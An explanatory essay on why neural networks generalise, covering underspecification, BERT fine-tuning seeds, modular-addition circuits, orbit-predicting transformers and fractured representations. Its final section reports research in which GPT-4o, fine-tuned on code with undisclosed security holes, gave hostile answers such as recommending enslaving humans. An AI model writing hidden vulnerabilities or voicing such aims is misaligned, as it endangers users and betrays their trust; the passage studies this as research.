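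The architecture also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies a simplified model that multiplies several matrices together. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as these matrices become wider, which is the first known case where it is provably worse than gradient descent. Adding more layers, however, makes guess-and-check better. Whether networks need gradient descent to generalise is still an open question. The title of *Deep lifts* (2026) asserts that they can generalise even with "the dumbest optimizer".

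Whether the volume hypothesis is right matters for the fitting account, because people who say that a model is "just the result of gradient descent" usually assume that the update rule is mainly responsible for which function the model learns. If the hypothesis is largely right, good generalisation comes mostly from the architecture and the data, and a quite different search through the same parameters would have found a similar function.

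### An older theory of generalisation

Wilson agrees that gradient descent is not needed to explain why large networks generalise, but he also thinks the whole subject is less mysterious than people make out. He writes that overparameterised models that generalise well have never required anyone to rethink generalisation.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms. Ordinarily, a polynomial of order 150 fitted to a few points on a straight line would swing widely between them. Wilson adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the order of each term, so the fit uses x¹⁵⁰ only if the lower terms can't fit the data. The same polynomial then gives a straight line for points on a line, a more complicated curve for more complicated data, and a perfect fit to pure noise. This is the behaviour that seemed so puzzling in the random-label experiments, but here it occurs in a kind of model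 that is well understood.

Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. It leaves every function available but favours some over others. A hard bias, such as allowing only straight lines, rules out some functions altogether.

He also points to a guarantee from older learning theory that applies to such models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

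Here n is the number of training examples, and P is the weight assigned to the learned function before seeing the data. The weights of all the functions sum to at most 1. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, a function that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P) of at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

For example, with 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), the square root is 0.24, so the true error is at most 24 percentage points above the training error. For a network that has memorised the random CIFAR-10 labels, which take about 166,000 bits, the square root is 1.07. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case, which is the right result for random labels.

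The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a network with millions of parameters can still get a useful guarantee if its trained weights compress well. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the classification error of one such network on CIFAR-10. He also reports that larger models can often be stored in less memory after training than smaller ones, which gives the larger models stronger guarantees.

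Wilson argues convincingly that good generalisation by large models doesn't contradict statistics. But the formula applies to a function that training has already found, so it explains why a compressible function that fits the data will do well, not why training finds compressible functions. Wilson calls larger models' stronger preference for them "a fascinating open question". The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. The functions that gave 1 and 2.5 for the input (1, 0) would both pass any test made up of inputs like (1, 1).

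### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave differently on other kinds of input.

Their first example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters. β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D individually.

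Suppose that cases grow by about 10% a day. Both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 fit this growth, since β − 1/D is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for the first pair and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for the second. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 15% of the population is infected with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second. Gradient descent can fit the early data with either pair, and D'Amour and colleagues found that the resulting forecast depends on the starting value of D.

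To look for the same problem in large networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images was of little use for predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

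Pairs of copies also gave different answers for 16% of the standard test images, even though their overall scores were almost equal. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, their answers differed for 51%.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data reward the wrong function. One skin-cancer classifier, for instance, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a second model trained the same way would probably rely on them too. When a model fails because of underspecification, a second one may well succeed, and the data and the loss cannot explain the difference.

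### A hundred copies of BERT

The clearest demonstration comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started with the same pre-trained weights and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that turned BERT's output into an answer.

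On held-out examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for "The doctor and the lawyer left" and "The lawyer left", but it fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

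| First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 67 | 33 |
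| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Fine-tuning led the copies to the same answers in some of these cases but not in others. Almost every copy got the passive sentences in the last row wrong, so the cause must be something they all shared, such as the training data or BERT's earlier training. In the first row, one copy got every pair wrong and another got two thirds right, even though they had the same architecture, data, loss and update rule, and almost the same score on the main test.

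McCoy and colleagues think the loss has many low points that are equally easy to reach, which makes the choice among them "essentially arbitrary". A later finding by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports the idea that the copies ended up in different places. They grouped the copies by whether their weights lay in the same valley of the loss, and the groups matched the division between copies that relied on the shortcut and those that used grammar.

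D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment, also redoing BERT's pre-training with different random seeds, and found that the pre-training seed affected the results too. BERT is small by today's standards, and better training data would probably have prevented this failure. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding examples that cover more kinds of sentences, or using models with stronger inductive biases. Either remedy would settle the cases it covers, but some cases that nobody has thought to test would remain unsettled.

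Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer varied, so they must account for the differences between the copies. But nobody could have told from the 100 orderings which copies would do well.

### Almost the same start

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a difference is enough to change the result of training. They made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two copies to different valleys of the loss. The same change later in training had no such effect.

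Pre-trained networks were far more stable, although more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable again. The result also needs careful interpretation, because networks with different weights can behave the same way. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections rearranges the weights without changing the function.

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, asked whether setting the starting weights more precisely would make the outcome more predictable. They measured the chance f(ε) that two starting points within a distance ε of each other lead to different outcomes, and fitted it with a power law:

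f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

If φ were 1, specifying the starting point twice as precisely would halve the chance of a different outcome. In a network with only four weights, trained with an unusually large step size, φ was 0.08, so halving the chance would take nearly 6,000 times the precision.

Ly and Gong also trained about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, φ was indistinguishable from zero even as they made the starting point ten billion times more precise. Half of the training labels in that example were wrong, and they counted two outcomes as different if different hidden units had dropped out of use. But they report similar results with correct labels, and also when they compared the functions the networks had learned.

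The update rule can affect which function training settles on more than the random start does. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. They compared stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon, using the same starting weights and the same order of examples. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the forecasts of two networks trained with different rules were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of networks that differed only in their random seed. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on a transformer.

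Across these comparisons, the two networks' errors differed in size by less than 0.7% of the typical error, while their forecasts differed by 5 to 17% of it. The researchers also used the forecasts to choose shares. Portfolios with similar returns for their risk differed by up to 58% in how much trading they required, which an investor would have noticed but the usual accuracy score doesn't measure. Financial data may be an extreme case, because they are so noisy that a simple linear model had the lowest error.

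In other cases, the range of functions that training might settle on is much narrower. Simon and colleagues describe image generators that had different architectures but produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. Researchers therefore need to measure how far the data and shared inductive biases determine the result for each kind of model and input.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose a mathematical theory of training called learning mechanics. It would describe training like the motion of a body, with the parameters moving through a space of possible values and the gradient acting as a force. They compare it to the physics of systems with enormous numbers of particles. The gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and learning mechanics would similarly describe averages over many weights and examples.

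No complete theory of this kind exists yet, but parts of it already make good predictions. The best known are scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new text falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. If the exponent for data were −0.1, each tenfold increase in data would lower the loss by about 21%. Engineers use such laws to decide how large a model to train, but they have to measure the exponent first because nobody can yet calculate it reliably from the data and the architecture.

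A second success concerns the step size. In the earlier example of fitting a line to two points, the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, was 5. Training no longer converged once the step size reached 0.4, which is 2 divided by the curvature. In a real network the curvature changes during training. When each step uses the full dataset, the highest curvature typically rises until it reaches 2 divided by the step size and then stays close to that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. They can now explain why the curvature stops rising there. The weights start to swing back and forth, and the swings push them towards flatter regions.

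Engineers can also use the theory to scale the starting weights and the step size as a network gets wider, so that a good step size found on a small model also works for a large one. The theory accurately predicts the error on new examples for networks simplified so that the output depends linearly on the parameters. Unlike real networks, however, these simplified networks do not learn new internal features.

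Simon and colleagues still list as an open question whether deep networks minimise some precise notion of complexity and, if so, which one. It might be the norm of the weights, the length of the shortest program, or something else. They also say that the theory should not try to describe everything, since a map that showed every detail of the world would have to be as large as the world.

Learning mechanics is the most ambitious attempt to build an explanation on the fitting account, and its successes are evidence that the account can lead to precise predictions. But those predictions are about averages. A mature version of the theory might predict that all 100 copies of BERT would score about 84% on the main test, and even how widely their scores would spread on sentences with swapped subjects. To predict which copy would get every such sentence wrong, it would have to track the details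 that it averages away.

You can know every output a network gives on its task and still not know how it produces them. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) took trained networks and gradually moved their weights in directions that barely affected the outputs. One small network had learned to remember three bits, and it stored each of the eight possible combinations as a fixed internal state. After its weights had moved far enough, the fixed states were gone and its internal activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, but it still gave the right answers. Another altered version also did the task correctly but began to lose its memories when it had to hold them for much longer.

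## What a trained network computes inside

Huang and colleagues deliberately changed weights to get networks that gave the same answers in different ways. Ordinary training also produces such networks. The clearest cases come from small tasks where researchers can check every possible input, which rules out different answers on untested inputs.

### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3. The same arithmetic works with any other whole number in place of 12.

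Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100%.

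This is another case of grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. Memorised answers don't help with new pairs, so by the end the network must have had some method. Nanda and colleagues found that method by studying the weights and the activity of the hidden units.

The steps are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. The first layer turns each number into a point on a circle. Each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.

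The middle of the network then combines the two angles, A and B, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 + 5, the first comes to −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and the second to 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, which is the position of 3. The angles add up to 450°, but a full turn brings you back to the same place, so wrapping around needs no extra step.

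The last layer scores every possible answer, and the network outputs the one with the highest score. An answer with angle C scores cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the answer 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, on the opposite side of the clock.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network gets a wider margin by using several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each step covers k times the angle it covers on the clock. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 52, one step covers 166°, nearly half a turn, so a neighbour of the right answer scores −0.97. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

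### Checking the method by interfering with it

Wave patterns in a network's activity could be a by-product that the network never uses. To test this, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network or replaced them with the computations they had proposed for those parts, and measured how the loss changed.

Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing each unit's activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss greatly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

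In the last test, the researchers kept only ten directions in the hidden units' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the loss halved. When they instead deleted those ten and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

This is much better evidence than a resemblance between the activity and a formula, because the formula can replace the units. Someone who knows the method can say which part to remove to make the network fail and why it succeeds on pairs it wasn't trained on, neither of which follows from "gradient descent reduced the loss". Finding this explanation took a lot of work by hand, though, for a network with one layer and one task.

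### Before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also used the method to show that grokking is less sudden than it looks. They measured how much the network relied on its five frequencies at each stage of training.

Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the losses on training and test pairs stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the answers on the training pairs, so the network was already moving from memorised answers to the circular method. The remaining memorised answers faded only after this gradual shift, and the test loss then dropped and accuracy jumped.

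Someone tracking the five frequencies could have seen the improvement coming, but the researchers needed the finished network to identify those frequencies. They say they cannot predict when such a jump will occur.

Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, seems to drive the change. Without it or some other form of regularisation, these networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between two circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step. One circuit memorises and the other generalises. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit because it produces equally strong scores with smaller weights. The training procedure therefore explains why one method replaced the other, but nobody could have told from it that the new method would involve circles.

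### Clocks and pizzas

The method described so far has to multiply cos A by cos B. A transformer can do this with attention, the part that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. In some of them, they fixed attention at a constant value so that it couldn't do this multiplication. Those networks also learned to get every sum right.

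Zhong and colleagues called the method that uses multiplication the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 10 + 5 is (−0.18, −0.18) and the midpoint for 1 + 2 is (0.68, 0.68). Both lie on the same diagonal line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3 on the clock. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint.

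This requires an absolute value, because a midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. Two ReLUs can compute it, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The numbers 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of a 12-hour clock, and so are 10 and 4. Both midpoints are at the exact centre, although the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 2. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but it has many pairs that come close. The two methods therefore give different scores:

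clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The clock score for the right answer is always 1. The pizza score for the right answer is 0.97 for 1 + 2 but 0.26 for 10 + 5, even though both sums equal 3 on a 12-hour clock.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They cut the constant-attention network down to one of its circles at a time and compared its outputs with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula for 75%. With one circle, this network got only 33% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91% right. A network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance.

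The intact networks gave the same answer to all 3,481 sums, because the circles in a pizza network compensate for each other's weaknesses. Like different ways of working out 17 × 23, the methods give the same answer when carried out correctly but lead to different mistakes when something goes wrong.

The researchers also varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks with little attention usually learned the pizza method and those with more attention usually learned the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. For wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention strength. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once.

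Many other networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer networks that got every validation sum right, only 34% placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along a line or on more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these.

### One algorithm or two?

Some researchers think the clock and the pizza are two forms of the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

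They argue that the networks do something similar with approximate sets. The units of each frequency respond to a different set of numbers that includes the right answer, and only the right answer gets strong support from the units of every frequency. The theory predicts that a network needs few frequencies, with the number growing only as the logarithm of the size of the clock. Pizza networks, clock networks and networks without attention all followed this pattern closely.

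McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to versions of a standard search procedure, which programmers can write with a linked list or a queue. The code differs, but most people would call it the same algorithm. So this part of the dispute is about the level of description, in Marr's sense. The abstract account captures what the networks have in common but leaves out the detail needed to predict which sums a pizza network will get wrong once it has lost some of its circles.

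A later paper from an overlapping group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes a stronger claim, about facts rather than levels. The group downloaded a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the first layer of hidden units after the attention step. For a given frequency, the activity of these units formed a flat disc, as the pizza method predicts. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two supposed types were almost indistinguishable at this layer. The group concludes that the pure clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

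They did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Those networks keep both angles, which form a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, so they regard these networks as part of the same family as the others.

If they are right, the clock and pizza algorithms are more closely related than their names suggest. But when Zhong and colleagues cut the two networks down to fewer circles, the networks failed in different ways, and a unified account still has to explain that.

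The finding that these networks use waves now looks very secure, but there is disagreement about how the waves combine. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the last step as a majority vote, in which each hidden unit adds support to several answers according to its own frequency and the right answer gets the most support. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that did the task with pictures instead of numbers. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis from modular addition to other operations with a similar structure.

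### Good orbits and false laws

Addition on a clock has a simple answer, so researchers had a fair chance of recognising the network's method. Planetary motion is a harder case. Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict a planet's position, but Newton's law of force also applied to falling apples and tides.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which of the two a network would resemble. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions.

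It did this extremely well. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. Then, for each of five random samples of solar systems, they had a program search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions.

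| Sample | Formula that best matched the predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these is Newton's law, and three do not contain the distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a simpler predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

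Heavy and light planets follow the same path around a much heavier sun, so an orbit does not reveal the planet's mass. To keep the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two true values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also tried a version with just two bodies of similar mass, and the formula was again wrong.

The formulas describe the fine-tuned network's bad guesses about force. They show that the original network's success with orbits gave it no usable understanding of force, but not that it contained five laws of gravity or that anything inside it corresponds to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

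This is less odd than it sounds because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, which kept every planet on an exact ellipse. A network can predict the data perfectly by continuing each ellipse, roughly as Kepler did, without computing a force.

### Testing how a network extends a few examples

The force test checks for one particular quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It is based on the idea that you can tell what theory a scientist holds from the conclusions they draw from very little data, and that the same should be true of a network.

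The simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay put. "Right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. After training a network to predict the next step, the researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences. If the network works with positions, it should give the same label to new sequences that end in the same place. They repeated this with 100 random labellings.

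A pretrained transformer scored 0.48 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, even though its preferred next step had always been legal. Without pretraining, it scored 0.27. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78, so a higher score was possible.

In the board game Othello, the transformer scored about 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, with or without earlier training. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. Earlier training probably didn't change the score because it had rewarded legal moves, and the networks had kept only as much of the board as they needed to produce them.

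For the orbits, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. It often made similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for very similar ones.

This test is useful because it measures what a network does with what it has learned. But fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad score might mean either that the information is missing or that a little further training isn't enough to access it. Researchers also have to name a candidate theory before they can test for it.

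### Two positions or a hundred

A year later, in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what had kept the network from learning Newton's law. They began with the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and made each bin a token. At the start of training, the network had no indication that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, so it had to learn the bins' spatial arrangement from the data.

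Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned the map only roughly. Reading a coordinate back from the network's internal code for each token gave an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network without accurate positions can hardly compute a distance, let alone a force that depends on the square of that distance.

So they gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers. This created a new problem. The network continues an orbit by using its own predictions as input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network much more tolerant of these errors. With a suitable amount of noise, the plain numbers gave better predictions than the tokens.

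The third change was the most interesting. They varied how many past positions the network could see.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. A planet with no force on it would repeat its last step exactly, and the force bends the path:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. The time step is 0.2, and the units are chosen so that the sun's pull at this distance gives an acceleration of 1 towards the centre. Without the force, the planet would move to (1.020, 0.199). The force subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals for a circular orbit. Kepler's method instead needs enough past positions to fit an ellipse, which it then follows to predict the next position.

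A linear probe tests whether a network encodes a quantity, by fitting a weighted sum of the network's internal activity to match it. When the network was given 2 past positions, a probe could predict the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999, but the parameters of the ellipse with only about 0.9. When the network was given 100 past positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force.

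The network with 100 positions also predicted better. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore mean choosing the one that encodes the force less well.

The paper describes its result as the difference between a "curve-fitter" and a "physicist". Gradient descent fitted both networks to the same orbits with the same kind of loss, so if only one is a curve-fitter, the word must refer to what the network computes, not how it was trained.

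### What a linear probe can't show

If a probe can accurately read a quantity from a network, that shows the quantity is available inside the network, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a hidden layer holds copies of two inputs, a and b, and the network outputs a + b. A probe could read a − b perfectly from that layer, although the network doesn't use a − b to compute its output.

This worry applies to the orbits because in Liu and colleagues' simplified data, with one planet and a fixed sun, the force depends only on the planet's current position. A layer that computes many functions of the position might by accident let someone read the force accurately. To rule this out, someone could change the encoded force inside the network and check whether the predicted position shifts as Newton's law requires. Nanda and colleagues base their case for the circular method on tests of this kind.

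Vafa and colleagues had given a similar reason for not relying on probes. When several descriptions of the world can be read from the same activity, a probe cannot show which one the network uses. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. For example, a researcher would need to know about Kepler's work to think of probing for an ellipse.

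The two orbit studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. One found that a network could not put force to use in a new task, and the other found that a network trained differently and on simpler data encodes force in a readable form. It would be useful to run the fine-tuning test on the network with two positions.

### Two skulls

The networks in the orbit studies differed in the data they received and in how well they predicted. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compared networks with effectively identical outputs for all inputs. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving that pixel's colour as output, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel position. The activity of each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture.

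One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Random mutation changed the weights and connections of the networks that drew the pictures, and nobody had a fixed target. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. A second network with the same architecture started from random weights and was trained by gradient descent to reproduce that skull, and its picture looks the same as the original.

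The bred and trained networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patches, and the two halves match only in the last layer. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink in the bred network, but it distorted the whole picture in the trained one.

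Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be separate affect each other.

A function with a single input can show why this might matter. Consider

y = w × |x|

y = u × max(0, x) + v × max(0, −x)

When w, u and v all equal 3, the two functions are identical, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them. If we then train both on one new example, in which x = 1 should give 4, gradient descent raises w to 4 in the first function, so x = −1 now gives 4 as well. In the second, it raises u to 4 but leaves v alone, so x = −1 still gives 3. The change carries over to negative x in the first function because w sets the output for both positive and negative x.

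The skulls are a striking demonstration, but the comparison favours the bred network. Its picture was whatever it happened to draw, so it is not surprising that it draws it neatly, whereas the trained network had to match a picture it did not originate. Visitors may also have preferred pictures whose offspring varied in sensible ways. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that breeding is a better way to build networks, and they present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

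Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but it got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. It may have added stationery and birds by separate mechanisms, or it may have used one mechanism that received a muddled input in the second case. Newer models make fewer such errors, but the researchers point out that this doesn't show that the models are any tidier internally. That is true, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test by asking models questions.

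### When the difference matters

Someone who only needs the answers to sums on a clock with 113 hours can list the network's 12,769 answers and ignore how it computes them. The list will stay correct as long as nobody changes the network. Similarly, someone who only wants to look at the skull has no reason to prefer one network over the other.

Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model, or to most other practical systems. The 100 copies of BERT agreed on ordinary test sentences and disagreed on unusual ones. The two ways of predicting orbits would probably disagree if a passing star gave a planet a sudden push. Newton's method would need only the next two positions, whereas a fit to the last hundred would mix the old ellipse with the new one. Liu and colleagues expect networks that encode forces to cope better with unfamiliar situations, though they call this speculation.

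Differences can also appear when somebody alters a network or trains it further. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) uses the skulls to argue that two networks can be equivalent to anyone who only observes them and still respond differently to an intervention. Vafa and colleagues have some evidence that this matters in practice. The networks that did better on their Othello probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as predicting which player has more pieces.

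The most detailed measurements again come from modular addition. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add on a 31-hour clock. Ordinary training with Adam spread the work over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer and left about 84 units nearly idle. The researchers then changed the update rule to give every unit a learning signal of the same size, which spread the work over the equivalent of 254 units. Both kinds of network used the circular method and had similar accuracy on new sums, at 99.8% and 97.6%.

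| Test | Work on 154 units | Work on 254 units |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units one can remove, weakest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Units removed, most important first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Passes through the data to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |
| Passes through the data to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The concentrated network is easier to shrink, while the spread-out one tolerates more damage to its most important units. The concentrated network learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the spread-out one. A new network needed 1,410 passes to learn subtraction, so earlier training on addition gave the spread-out network no advantage. When Sager and colleagues removed the idle units from the concentrated network, it lost about two thirds of its advantage, which suggests that it had mostly used those units to learn subtraction.

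Knowing the algorithm is enough to predict part of this table. Subtraction can reuse the same circles as addition, but multiplication can't, and a new network learned multiplication in 1,200 passes, faster than either trained network. Because the algorithm is the same in both columns, you also have to know how many units were idle to explain why only one of the trained networks had a head start on subtraction.

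## How later training changes a language model's behaviour

The concentrated network that Sager and colleagues trained on addition learned subtraction quickly because of what the earlier training had left in it. Developers rely on a similar effect when they fine-tune a language model. Pre-training has already shaped the weights, so a few thousand further examples can turn a predictor of web text into a polite assistant. These examples cover almost none of the questions people will ask, so the model's behaviour on the rest depends on how far the change spreads beyond the examples. It sometimes spreads much further than expected.

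### Insecure code

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 short coding exchanges. In each, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some answers recommended enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the eight questions.

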